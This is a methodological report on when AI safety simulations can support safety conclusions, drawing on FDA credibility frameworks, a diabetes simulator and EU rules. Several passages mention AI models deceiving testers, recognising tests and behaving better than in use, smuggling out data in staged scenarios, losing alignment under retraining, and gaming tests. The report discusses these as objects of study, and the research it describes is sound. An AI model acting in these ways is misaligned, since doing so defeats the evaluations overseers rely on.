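# When a simulation result can support a safety conclusion about AI systems

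## Simulations and the safety conclusions drawn from them

A simulation study runs a stand-in for a system, or for the system's surroundings, and draws conclusions about the real thing. The stand-in can be a physical model, such as the working water model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to study possible engineering works there. Most stand-ins today are computer programs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) treats the program as only one part of a study that also includes choosing a model, interpreting the output, and justifying the conclusions drawn from it about the world. The entry quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg's warning that simulation results "are not automatically reliable".

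Researchers in AI safety use simulations to study whether an AI system will stay aligned, that is, keep doing what its developers and users intend. The target system is the real AI system, or population of systems, that a conclusion is about. Often researchers cannot experiment on it directly, and sometimes it does not exist yet. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) wanted to know how people's values would develop in a society where everyone relies on a personal AI assistant. No such society exists to observe, so they modeled one with equations.

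In other cases the system exists, but the failure is too rare to wait for or too harmful to allow. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at OpenAI. If testers let an unreleased model act on live systems, it could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes during the test, which are the harms the test is supposed to forecast. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025) makes the same case for outcomes such as an AI system seizing control, which a simulation can play out in full.

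### Four kinds of simulation

These studies differ in how much of the target system they contain. A rule-based simulation contains none of it, only equations or programmed rules. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represents a "belief" as two numbers, one for how much good the belief does in the world and one for how good it looks on an alignment test. A "model" is a bundle of these beliefs, and no language model is involved. Bundles with high test scores leave more copies in the next generation, and the program tracks how many beliefs that look good but do harm survive. Such programs need few resources to run, and their assumptions are explicit. Tomašev and colleagues recommend them for generating hypotheses that researchers can then test in more resource-intensive simulations, but add that no simulation can replace studying the technology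 in use.

Small trained networks involve real learning, and they are small enough for a researcher to train many times. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on maths answers with the final result in a box. The box stood in for any habit that a developer might want a model to show everywhere. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions outside maths. When each training answer also contained a sentence stating the rule, it boxed 94.5%. When the added sentence was neutral and never mentioned boxes, it still boxed 62.5%, and De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Training a network can produce results like this one that nobody programmed in, which is much of the reason to train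 a network instead of writing rules.

The next step up is to take a large model of the kind people actually use and invent only its surroundings. In a staged scenario, the people, files or tools are fictional, and the model may have a chance to let someone die or smuggle out data in its own interest. Other studies surround the model with simulated users, or build societies of language models that talk to each other.

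Replay is the kind of simulation that keeps the most of the target system. Williams and colleagues cut off a real past conversation after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. The model is the one the company plans to release and the user's words are real, but any tools the model calls may still be simulated.

A study that includes more of the target system is not better for every question. Replay of this sort produces a single reply, so it cannot represent what ten rounds of retraining do to a model, while Eicher's generations at least can. Some studies also mix the kinds, as when de la Fuente and Conmy put some of their small networks through staged scenarios.

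### Five conclusions from weak to strong

Take the claim that alignment survives repeated retraining. It matters in practice because companies keep retraining their models, to add knowledge or to fit them to a customer's work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) warns that every such round puts alignment at risk, even when the new training data are harmless. *SafeAnchor* (2026) goes further and argues that successive rounds compound the damage. A researcher who simulates this could be after any of five conclusions. Here is each of them, with the retraining claim put in that form (the figures are invented):

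1. A failure is possible. "At least one aligned model loses its alignment after some series of retraining rounds."
2. A given mechanism can produce the failure. "Harmless training data are enough to wear alignment away, with nobody attacking the model."
3. One safeguard works better than another. "Models that first trained on documents about their principles keep more of their alignment over ten rounds than models that trained only on examples of good behaviour."
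4. The failure occurs at a stated rate. "Of the models in this family that customers retrain ten times, between 2% and 5% end up obeying requests that they used to refuse."
5. The system is safe enough to use. "The company can retrain this model every month for a year and keep it in service without repeating the full safety tests."

A single simulated failure can support the conclusion that a system can fail. The conclusion that a system is safe enough requires a failure rate, plus a judgement about how much harm each failure does and how much harm is acceptable. No simulation supplies that judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, in science generally, detailed numerical predictions may need stricter standards of evidence than claims about the broad behaviour of a class of systems.

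De la Fuente and Conmy also tested retraining directly, and their findings show how far up this list one result can support a conclusion. They began with two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to misbehave less in staged scenarios. One version had been trained only on example responses, while the other had first been trained on documents about the principles behind them. They then trained both further on harmless data, which consisted of generic instructions paired with the original model's own answers. Misbehaviour increased in both. At the worst point, the examples-only version had lost 88% of its improvement and the other version 39%.

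This result settles the first conclusion for this model and this kind of misbehaviour. It is good evidence for the second, since nothing in the later data was hostile. It is only suggestive for the third, because each version was trained through the later phase only once, and the paper calls the result directional rather than precise. The experiment also covered one phase of retraining, while the claim was about many. The result provides almost no support for estimating a rate among real deployed models or for deciding to keep using one.

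### Two inferences in every study

A simulation study always involves two separate inferences. The first is from the study's runs to how the simulation behaves in general. A run is one execution of a program, or one training of a network, with its own random seed. The second is from the simulation to the target system. More runs strengthen only the first inference.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times. In one setting, a tenth of the beliefs came from a cluster that scored well and did harm, and by the end deceptive beliefs made up 0.318 of the population on average, with a standard deviation of 0.063 between runs. Fifty runs estimate that average to within about 0.01 (one standard error), and 5,000 runs would estimate it to within 0.001. More runs cannot test whether real models hold beliefs in clusters like these, or whether a tenth is close to the real share, because Eicher chose those values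 and did not measure them.

Kalai proposes testing the process that produces models, rather than one finished model, by running it in many simulated environments, each with its own training data and definition of failure. If the process failed in 1% of environments, it would get through 300 randomly drawn ones without a failure only about 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs are decent evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. This guarantee covers further draws from the same collection of environments. As Kalai says, it applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from that collection, and the theorem can't be used to determine whether it is.

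Replaying a large sample of conversations does not ensure that the results predict behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For one misbehaviour, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate after release was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between their test set-up and the live product. A larger sample would have made the forecast more precise without correcting that error.

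The stand-ins that most resemble the target system are also expensive. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports results from five seeds per configuration for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but from only one seed at 70 billion because of the expense. How much a single seed matters depends on what the conclusion is about. If it is about one particular model that a company is about to release, that model is the whole population, and the relevant sample size is the number of replies testers collect from it. But for a conclusion about models trained in a certain way, one training run is a sample of one, however many replies it yields.

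### Finding a failure and finding none

One model that loses its alignment when retrained refutes the claim that alignment always survives retraining, but ten models that keep theirs do not establish it. This asymmetry is largest for rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once is just under 10%, so testers should expect a clean result whether or not the danger exists.

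A simulation may also find no failures for reasons other than sample size. Replay can find only the failures that the replayed conversations trigger. A rule-based program cannot produce a failure if its author left out the conditions that failure needs. The scoring may miss a failure that occurred, or the model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Wendy Parker's test for whether a simulation result supports a hypothesis, which is whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give that result if the hypothesis were false. A result of "no failures found" passes this test if the simulation would probably have caught a failure had there been one. Researchers can check this by training a model to have a known fault and seeing whether their tests detect it. Such a model is called a model organism.

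Parker's question also applies to positive findings, which limits the asymmetry. A real trained model's failure in a staged scenario shows that the model can fail, at least in similar situations. But when deception spreads in a rule-based simulation, the author may have written rules that made it inevitable. The finding shows that the assumptions lead to the failure, but someone still has to show that they hold for real systems.

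### Verification, calibration and validation

Three kinds of check are relevant to these inferences, and researchers often mix up their names, so it is useful to fix their meanings. Suppose a commuter builds a spreadsheet to predict how long her drive to work will take, using the distance, her usual speed, and the number of traffic lights multiplied by the average wait at each.

Verification is checking that the program correctly computes the described model. A commuter who has modeled her drive to work in a spreadsheet can calculate one trip by hand and see whether the spreadsheet gives the same answer. Calibration is setting the model's parameters from measurements of the target system, so she times her waits at the lights for a week and enters the average. Validation is comparing the output with observations that weren't used to build or calibrate the model, so she predicts the next week's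 drives and then times them. Agreement with the week she had already used would be little evidence that the model is accurate. An error of five minutes may not matter for getting to the office but may matter a great deal for an ambulance, so whether it is acceptable depends on the context of use, meaning the exact question the simulation is to help answer and how much the decision relies on the simulation.

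Eicher derives a formula for the share of deceptive beliefs at the start of his simplest simulations, 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ is the correlation between how good a belief looks and how good it is. The share falls from a quarter with no correlation to zero with perfect correlation. He describes this formula as "validating" that the program handles its distributions properly. This report calls that verification, because it compares a program with its own mathematics and involves no real AI system. Williams and colleagues use "calibration" for how close their forecasts came to the real rates after release, which this report calls validation.

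Some philosophers have wanted to keep the checks strictly separate. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued in 2009 that whether the computer's solutions are close enough to the true ones is a purely mathematical question, independent of whether the model represents its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an objection, drawing on Winsberg's work, that modellers sometimes choose equations partly because their errors cancel errors the computer introduces. They adjust the model and the method of calculation together, by trial and error, until the combination works. In such cases nobody can certify the equations first and the program afterwards. Nobody in that dispute thinks the distinction is useless. A simulation that has passed verification has met only one of the demands on it, and for most AI safety simulations that is the easiest one to meet.

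## What medicine, engineering and AI rules ask of simulation evidence

Makers of medical devices send regulators simulated test results as well as physical ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it judges whether to trust these simulations in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), partly because manufacturers often gave no clear reason for trusting theirs. The guidance builds on V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018. Under both, the evidence a simulation needs depends on how much harm could result from wrongly relying on it. FDA guidance is a recommendation, not law, so a manufacturer may make its case in another way.

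### One AI simulation used twice

The FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the framework's nine steps in an FDA webinar of the same title (2024). His examples were devices such as metal implants, but the steps are easy to try on an AI case.

A hypothetical company sells a large language model and lets customers retrain it every month. The company has two recipes for the model's safety training, A and B, and tries each on a small model from the same family. It trains both small models for twelve rounds on invented customer data, then sends each one 1,000 harmful requests. The recipe B model complies with 40 of them and the recipe A model with none. The company could use this result as a reason to test recipe A before recipe B on the large model, or it could release a large model trained with recipe A based on this result alone.

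The first step is to state the question of interest, which must be about the real world and fairly precise. Pathmanathan gives whether a device is safe as an example of a question that is too broad. A better one is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst load it is likely to bear. When the company uses its result as a hint, the question is which recipe to develop further. For the release, the company might ask whether the large model will obey fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests after a year of customer retraining. Whether the small model keeps refusing is the wrong question in both cases, because it is about the simulation.

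The second step is to describe the context of use, which is the FDA's term for the simulation's role in answering the question. The company would write down what it simulated, where the inputs came from, how the output bears on the question, and what other evidence it will use. It has a set of experiments on the large model as other evidence for the hint, but none for the release.

In the third step, the company rates the risk of relying on the simulation, which has two parts. Model influence is how much the simulation counts compared with the other evidence ("model" here means the simulation, not the AI). Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm would be if the company answered the question wrongly. Pathmanathan stressed in the webinar that the consequence doesn't depend on the simulation and would be the same however the company reached its wrong answer.

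For the hint, both ratings are low. If recipe B is actually better, the company loses some computing time and finds out from the larger experiments. For the release, both ratings are high, because a mistake means the product helps people do harm, and no other evidence would catch the mistake first.

A company can reduce the influence of a simulation even when it can't reduce the consequence. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance on drugs, illustrates this with two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the overall risk is high. In the other, an AI system inspects the fill level of medicine vials. The consequence is again high, because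 a wrong volume can lead to medication errors, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from every batch, so the influence is low and the overall risk is medium. The AI company could similarly retrain the large model itself for a few rounds and test it before release.

### Setting goals and judging the evidence

In the fourth step the manufacturer chooses what evidence to collect. Another of Pathmanathan's talks, *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (2024), lists the FDA's eight categories of evidence. Two are tests of the code and estimates of numerical error and uncertainty. A third is calibration results. Three more are forms of validation, in which the manufacturer compares the simulation with laboratory tests, with animals or individual patients, or with data on a whole population. The last two are emergent behaviour,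 where the simulation reproduces a real phenomenon that nobody built into it, and plausibility, where the manufacturer argues that the assumptions are reasonable.

According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy that summarised the FDA's guidance, plausibility is generally a weaker argument because it doesn't test any predictions, though the FDA itself does not present these categories as a ranking. A manufacturer that relies mainly on plausibility should explain why it has no validation. Many AI simulations would need that explanation, including Eicher's simulation of evolving populations of beliefs, because he chose the starting values himself.

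In the fifth step, the manufacturer uses the risk rating to set goals for the evidence. For each piece of evidence, the manufacturer lists the aspects that affect its quality and gives each one a scale of rigour. V&V 40's scale for the number of physical samples in a validation test has three levels: a single sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. If the risk is medium, the manufacturer can justify aiming for the middle level.

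For the AI company, the equivalent of a physical sample is a large model that has been retrained for a year. The company needs few or none of these to use the simulation result as a hint. To support the release, it would want many, and it might already have some. If it trained small and large versions of earlier models, and customers retrained the large ones, it can check whether the small versions would have predicted what happened to the large ones. That would be real validation, though the company would still have to argue that the new model resembles the old ones.

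The manufacturer then judges twice whether the evidence is adequate. In the sixth step, before collecting the evidence, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence should be enough, and the FDA recommends discussing the plan with the agency at this point. In the seventh step, the manufacturer carries out the plan. In the eighth, it judges whether the evidence it collected supports the intended use. If the results fall short of a goal, the manufacturer can still argue that they are adequate, but it has to give reasons. It also has to compare the predictions, with their uncertainties, against whatever threshold separates safe from unsafe. In the ninth step, it reports all of this separately from the simulation's results.

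The AI company's release fails at the eighth step even if the small model is a perfect stand-in for the large one. The company set a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 requests and saw none in 1,000. But a model that obeys 3 in every 1,000 harmful requests would still show no failures in such a test about 5% of the time, so the result does not rule out a failure rate three times the limit.

The framework does not produce a score. Pathmanathan calls the final assessment a "subjective decision" based on all the evidence and on engineering and clinical judgement, and his colleague Brent Craven said in the webinar that V&V 40 has no quantitative way to rate credibility either. A manufacturer could therefore persuade itself of a favourable answer. The written plan and the early discussion with the FDA limit this risk by setting the goals before anyone knows the results. An AI company that applied the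 framework by itself would have no outside party involved in setting those goals.

An audience member at the webinar asked whether a manufacturer could rely entirely on simulation for a class III device, the highest-risk category. Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA review team, said that this was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", because influence would be at its maximum and consequence near its maximum. He thought combining simulated patients with real clinical data would be easier. The AI company's release also rates high on both influence and consequence.

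### What the guidance leaves out

The FDA's device guidance applies to simulations based on first principles, such as the physics of stress in metal or a known biological mechanism. It excludes statistical models, machine learning and AI. When a simulation combines both kinds of model, the FDA advises manufacturers to separate them as far as possible and use the guidance only for the first-principles part.

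Most AI safety simulations therefore fall outside the FDA's framework. Small trained networks, staged scenarios and replay are all built around a trained network. Rule-based simulations seem closer to what the FDA had in mind because they consist of equations, but those equations aren't necessarily first principles. Newton's laws had been tested for centuries before anyone used them to simulate an implant, whereas the rules for how deceptive beliefs spread among AI models have no such record. A developer can borrow the framework's reasoning but can't claim that following it would satisfy the FDA.

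The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development takes the question of interest, the context of use and the two-part risk rating from V&V 40, and notes that ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models. The draft's later steps differ from the standard's. A drug company has to describe the AI model's structure and training, and show that the training data were relevant and reliable. In some uses it also has to keep checking the model, because performance can change when new inputs differ from the training data.

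The FDA's newer *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) goes further. It is the American version of a guideline that drug regulators and companies agreed on internationally in January 2026. It covers machine learning and agent-based models (simulations of many individuals who follow rules) as well as more traditional methods, and it has the same basic elements as the device guidance. If a simulation is the only support for a decision, its influence on that decision generally counts as high. The FDA encourages companies to validate against independent data, which it says can be essential for some uses, and recommends writing analysis plans in advance.

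In these drug documents, AI is a tool for learning about patients or products, and a company can check its output against actual patients and products. A developer would check an AI safety simulation against another AI system. The logic of validation is the same, but the developer may have little or no record of how that system behaves, especially before release.

### The diabetes simulator

In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova (the UVA/Padova simulator) as a substitute for animal trials of artificial pancreas algorithms, according to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. An artificial pancreas automatically supplies insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, to people with type 1 diabetes, who produce too little of it. It uses a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that decides how much insulin to deliver.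 A faulty algorithm can kill, so developers have to test it before they try it on people.

The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues created them by drawing parameters from distributions that describe real people with the disease. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes a version with 13 differential equations and 36 physiological parameters for each patient. The simulator also imitates the errors of real sensors and pumps. A simulated day takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so developers can test an algorithm under extreme conditions they would never impose on a person.

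The simulator replaced animal trials, but human trials still came afterwards. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in the simulator "does not guarantee" good performance in people. The simulator can expose unstable algorithms and rule out inefficient ones. In the FDA's terms, it had a good deal of influence over which algorithms went on to human trials and much less over whether patients would eventually use them.

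The evidence for the simulator included comparisons with people, and *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that simulated and human measurements agreed. But *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* explains that the 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose. Hypoglycaemia is the most important failure to predict for a machine that delivers insulin, because too much insulin causes it. In 2013 Chiara Dalla Man and colleagues changed how the simulator modelled insulin's action at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. A simulator can therefore agree with real data in general and still be wrong about the outcome people most need to avoid. Anyone who validates an AI simulation on ordinary behaviour and then uses it to forecast rare, serious failures runs the same risk.

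Another flaw, present in both the 2008 and 2013 versions, was that a simulated patient had the same glucose response to the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner, although real people's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* credits the 2017 version with fixing this. The developers calibrated that version with data from a meal test that used chemical tracers, and its simulated daily glucose levels closely matched readings from real glucose monitors.

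The lack of a daily rhythm made little difference in the simulator's first version, which was for single meals, but it matters in studies of several meals. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a version without the rhythm and acknowledged that this could limit what its multi-meal simulations show. Researchers have also extended the simulator to new treatments, which required new human data. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* added the long-acting insulin degludec using measurements from patients who had taken repeated doses of it.

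An AI developer could copy this arrangement. It would use the simulation results to choose which models go on to a small, closely watched trial with real users, and the trial results to choose which of those to release more widely.

### The objection that AI has no governing equations

A sceptic could say that the diabetes simulator is a poor precedent, because physiologists know enough about how insulin affects glucose to express it in equations. No comparable equations predict whether a language model will still refuse a harmful request after a year of retraining.

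This is a serious objection, because good equations let people draw conclusions about conditions they haven't tested. An engineer who has measured an implant under two loads can use mechanics to predict what will happen between them, and often some way beyond them. Language models are less predictable. A model may refuse a request and then comply with a slightly reworded version, so two successful tests are weak evidence about the cases in between. Extrapolating from a small model to a large one, or from one round of retraining to twelve, is just as hard without a theory of what changes along the way.

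The usual reply is that the context of use and comparison with real data matter whether or not a simulation is built on equations. That seems correct, though incomplete. The first three steps of the FDA's framework don't depend on how a simulation works inside, which is why the FDA could apply them to AI as well. Validation doesn't either, since it only compares outputs with observations. A simulation built on equations can also be wrong, as the diabetes simulator was about hypoglycaemia in 2008.

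But the reply shows only that the framework applies to AI simulations, not that they can pass. Without trusted equations, a developer has to rely more on validation. This means comparing simulated results with real ones across the whole range of conditions in which the model will operate, and repeating the comparisons when the model or its users change. Sometimes no comparison is possible, as with the future society that Tomašev and colleagues modeled. A simulation like that shouldn't be the main basis for a decision with serious consequences.

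AI developers have one advantage over device makers, who cannot put a real patient inside a simulation. A developer can run an exact copy of its model in a staged scenario or a replay, so it doesn't need equations to represent the model. The errors come from everything around the model, such as invented users or simulated tools. A company can measure those errors by checking its forecasts after release, as OpenAI did with replay. The sceptic's objection is therefore strongest against rule-based simulations and small networks, which don't contain the target system.

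### What AI rules require

No AI regulator has an equivalent of the diabetes simulator, and the rules for AI are much newer. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on AI evaluation, but it is not a regulator and its guidance is voluntary.

In July 2025, the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. The chapter applies to few companies. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 would have to meet the law's obligations on systemic risk, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*.

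*Overview of the Code of Practice* lists simulations, adversarial testing and monitoring after release among the methods AI companies can use to analyse risks. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies accept that they will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, except when a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A simulation that found no failures would rarely qualify for that exception, because it can miss a rare failure in many ways.

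The code is more specific about elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can really do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises this part in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Companies have to minimise the chance that a test underestimates the model or that the model deceives its testers, for example by giving it more computing time, better tools or extra training. The effort has to match what people who want to misuse the model could manage and the setting in which the company expects people to use it.

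The last requirement resembles the FDA's context of use, but elicitation and validation solve different problems. Good elicitation makes a test less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show how often a failure will happen once the model is in use. To learn that, a company still has to compare its forecasts with real outcomes.

Companies that sign the code must also bring in qualified, independent evaluators, as the institute explains in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They can skip this if they have already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if they made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and found none. The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safety measures. This would partly replace the outside check that device makers get when they discuss their plans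 with the FDA. It would also make the imaginary company's second plan hard to defend, because the evaluators would want to test the large model and the company has tested only a small one.

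## Models built from equations and rules, and how they could be calibrated

Anyone who doubts the result of a rule-based simulation can inspect only the rules and numbers that its author put in, but the rules are often short enough to check by hand. Eicher's simulation of evolving beliefs and Tomašev and colleagues' model of personal AI assistants are both simple enough that a reader can reproduce several of their main findings with only a calculator.

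### How Eicher's beliefs evolve

Eicher gives every belief a true value v (the good it does) and a test signal a (how good it looks). A deceptive belief has a negative v and a positive a. A higher ρ, the correlation between v and a, means a better test. In the parameter files included in an earlier write-up of the study, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, each simulated model has 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000, a population has 300 models, and a run lasts 100 generations.

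In the basic version, the program asks every model 100 questions. Each question activates a random tenth of all beliefs, and a model's score is the average test signal of the activated beliefs it holds. The chance that a model becomes a parent is proportional to e^(β × score), where β is the strength of selection. At the usual β of 5, a model that scores 0.2 higher than another leaves about 2.7 times as many copies on average, and at a β of 15 it leaves about 20 times as many. Selection does not use the true value v, so a harmful belief dies out only if it also tends to score badly.

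Eicher adds complications in five levels. Level 0 varies ρ and β one at a time, and Level 1 varies them together. Level 2 sorts the beliefs into three clusters. Level 3 adds mutation, and Level 4 lets the tests and the testers change during the run.

How many beliefs are deceptive before any selection happens? At the first two levels, geometry gives the answer. Eicher makes each belief from two independent random numbers, Z₁ and Z₂, both from the standard bell curve:

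v = Z₁
a = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)Z₂

Many such pairs (Z₁, Z₂), plotted as points, form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction from the centre. The share of points in any wedge with its tip at the centre is therefore the wedge's angle divided by 360°. One straight line through the centre separates harmful beliefs from good ones, and another separates high scores from low scores. Deceptive beliefs fill one of the wedges between the two lines, and its angle is arccos(ρ). Dividing that angle by 2π, a full circle in radians, gives Eicher's formula, 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π. At ρ = 0.5 the wedge is 60° wide and holds 16.7% of beliefs. At ρ = 0.8 it is 36.9° wide and holds 10.2%.

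Eicher can use these figures to verify his program, since a mismatch in the starting populations would reveal a bug, such as a wrong sign. For validation, he would need a count of behaviours in real models that look good but are harmful.

Selection then raises the deceptive share from a quarter to an average of 0.347 when the test is useless (ρ = 0), and reduces it to zero when the test is perfect (ρ = 1). As ρ goes from 0 to 1, the average true value of the final population rises from −0.028 to 0.398. Fewer deceptive models emerge when the tester is better at telling which beliefs do good, a lesson Eicher calls "relatively trivial".

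These numbers are predictable. Children at this level are exact copies of their parents, so selection can do no better than fill the population with copies of the best starting model. A model's score is an average over 50 beliefs, so starting scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14 (1/√50), and the best of 300 should score about 0.4. Eicher's populations end with scores of 0.39 to 0.43. If selection raises the average test signal by 0.4, it should raise the average true value by ρ × 0.4, or 0.2 when ρ is 0.5. Eicher reports 0.17 to 0.23 in the runs that vary β, where the parameter files set ρ to 0.5.

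The same reasoning explains why β has little effect on the final population. Stronger selection makes the best starting model take over sooner, but roughly the same model takes over each time. The final deceptive share stays between 0.190 and 0.214 across all settings of β from 1 to 15. This calculation is a more demanding verification test than the starting formula because it covers what the program does after evolution begins.

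### The rise from 0.1 to 0.318

Eicher's most alarming number comes from Level 2. He draws beliefs from a benign cluster (mean value 0.7, mean test signal 0.7), a neutral cluster (0.1 and 0.2), and a deceptive cluster (−0.7 and 0.7). He writes that when the initial proportion of the deceptive cluster is "just 0.1", the final deceptive ratio rises to 0.318. He calls this pattern troubling, and it sounds as if deceptive beliefs have tripled.

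But the two figures measure different things. The 0.1 sets the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 0.318 is the share of all beliefs, from any cluster, that have a negative value and a positive test signal. Because the clusters are wide and overlap, many beliefs from the neutral cluster do some harm and still score above zero on the test.

The parameter files in *Evolution of Alignment and Values* make a fair comparison possible. They use the same cluster centres as the paper, and give each cluster a standard deviation of 0.5 for value and 0.3 for test signal. They also show that a setting of 0.1 doesn't mean a tenth of beliefs. The other two clusters stay at 0.3 each, and Eicher says that setting the deceptive cluster to 0.3 makes all three equal, so the program must rescale the shares to add up to 1. A setting of 0.1 therefore means one belief in seven. The starting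 population then looks like this:

| Cluster | Share of all beliefs | Share of the cluster that counts as deceptive | Contribution to the deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 42.9% | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Neutral | 42.9% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Deceptive | 14.3% | 91.0% | 13.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 29.9% |

If the paper kept these spreads, the deceptive share barely rose, from about 0.30 to 0.318. At the start, the neutral cluster contributed as many deceptive beliefs as the deceptive cluster did.

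The rest of the finding, that a hundred generations of alignment testing did not reduce the share, also follows from the set-up. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average test signal, so the test can't separate them and mainly removes neutral ones. Across the pool, the correlation between value and test signal is only about 0.1. Level 2 therefore simulates a very poor test, and its results don't show what clustering would do with a good one.

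### Mutation and better tests

At Level 3, a child model replaces some of its beliefs with random ones from the pool, at a rate of 1% in the parameter files. Eicher compares this to fine-tuning, where a new model differs slightly from its parent. With this mutation, selection can produce sets of beliefs that are better than those of any starting model. At β = 15, the final test score is 0.962, compared with 0.698 without mutation.

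Although test scores rose by 38%, the simulated models' true value did not improve. With mutation and β = 15, it averaged −0.083, compared with −0.048 to −0.080 in the Level 2 runs, depending on β. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

At Level 4 the testers respond. In one scenario they add questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, which by itself lowers the average true value by 0.060 compared with the baseline. In another they get better at recognising harmful beliefs, which raises true value by 0.048 and lowers the deceptive share by 0.044, but also lowers test scores by 0.101. When Eicher combines both changes with mutation, true value rises by 0.122, the deceptive share falls by 0.087, and test scores stay about the same. He concludes that no single safeguard is enough and that combining them produces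 an "emergent synergy".

The benefit of better testers is an input to this simulation, though. The program models improvement by raising the correlation between value and test signal during the run, and Level 0 had already shown that a higher correlation means fewer deceptive beliefs. The synergy is also hard to isolate. In the earlier write-up's files, the combined scenario has testers aim for a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9, lets them improve and add questions more often, and uses questions that cover more of the beliefs. Any of these changes could account for part of the gain. Eicher notes that he has not tested the safeguards in pairs.

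### An assistant that holds on to old values

Eicher's populations go wrong because the test is inaccurate, while the problem in Tomašev and colleagues' model is the AI's outdated information.

Each simulated person has a set of values V, written as 60 numbers. Their personal assistant has an estimate M of those values. The environment E is the set of values that would serve the person best in current conditions, and it drifts over time. At each step, the simulation updates the assistant and the person like this:

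new M = M + λ(V − M)
new V = V + w_learn(E − V) + α(M − V) + w_soc(neighbours' average − V) + small random changes

The assistant thus moves a fraction λ of the way towards what the person values now. The person moves towards what the environment rewards, the assistant's picture of them, and their neighbours. The parameter α measures how strongly the assistant influences its user. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this is an unusual use of the term.

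Suppose that E drifts at a steady speed s, and consider one person without neighbours. Eventually the person and the assistant both move at speed s too, but each at some distance behind. The assistant has to trail the person by s/λ, because that is the gap at which its updates keep pace. Its backward pull on the person is then αs/λ. To keep moving at speed s despite this pull, the person has to be far enough behind the environment for learning to make up the difference:

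person's distance behind the environment = s(1 + α/λ)/w_learn

This is the paper's main result. The distance always grows with α, so every fixed strength of influence has a drawback. This creates a risk of value lock-in, in which assistants tie people to values that no longer suit their circumstances. To counter this, Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that relaxes its influence when its user needs to adapt, and learns the user's new values faster.

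The formula also shows how much the size of the effect depends on the parameter values. With the default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w_learn 0.05, and a drift of 0.002 per step), the person trails by 0.08, twice the 0.04 with no assistant, but the utility that the person's own values bring falls only from 0.997 to 0.987. If α is 0.5, it falls to 0.89. The theorem proves the direction of the effect but not whether it is large enough to matter, and Tomašev and colleagues give no measurements to support their default values.

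Even the direction of the result depends on the assumption that the assistant can only pull its user towards the past. A real assistant might also tell people about changes they hadn't noticed, which in this model would mean a higher w_learn. At the default settings, an assistant that doubled its user's rate of learning would cancel out its pull towards the past, and one that more than doubled it would leave the user closer to the environment than they would be alone.

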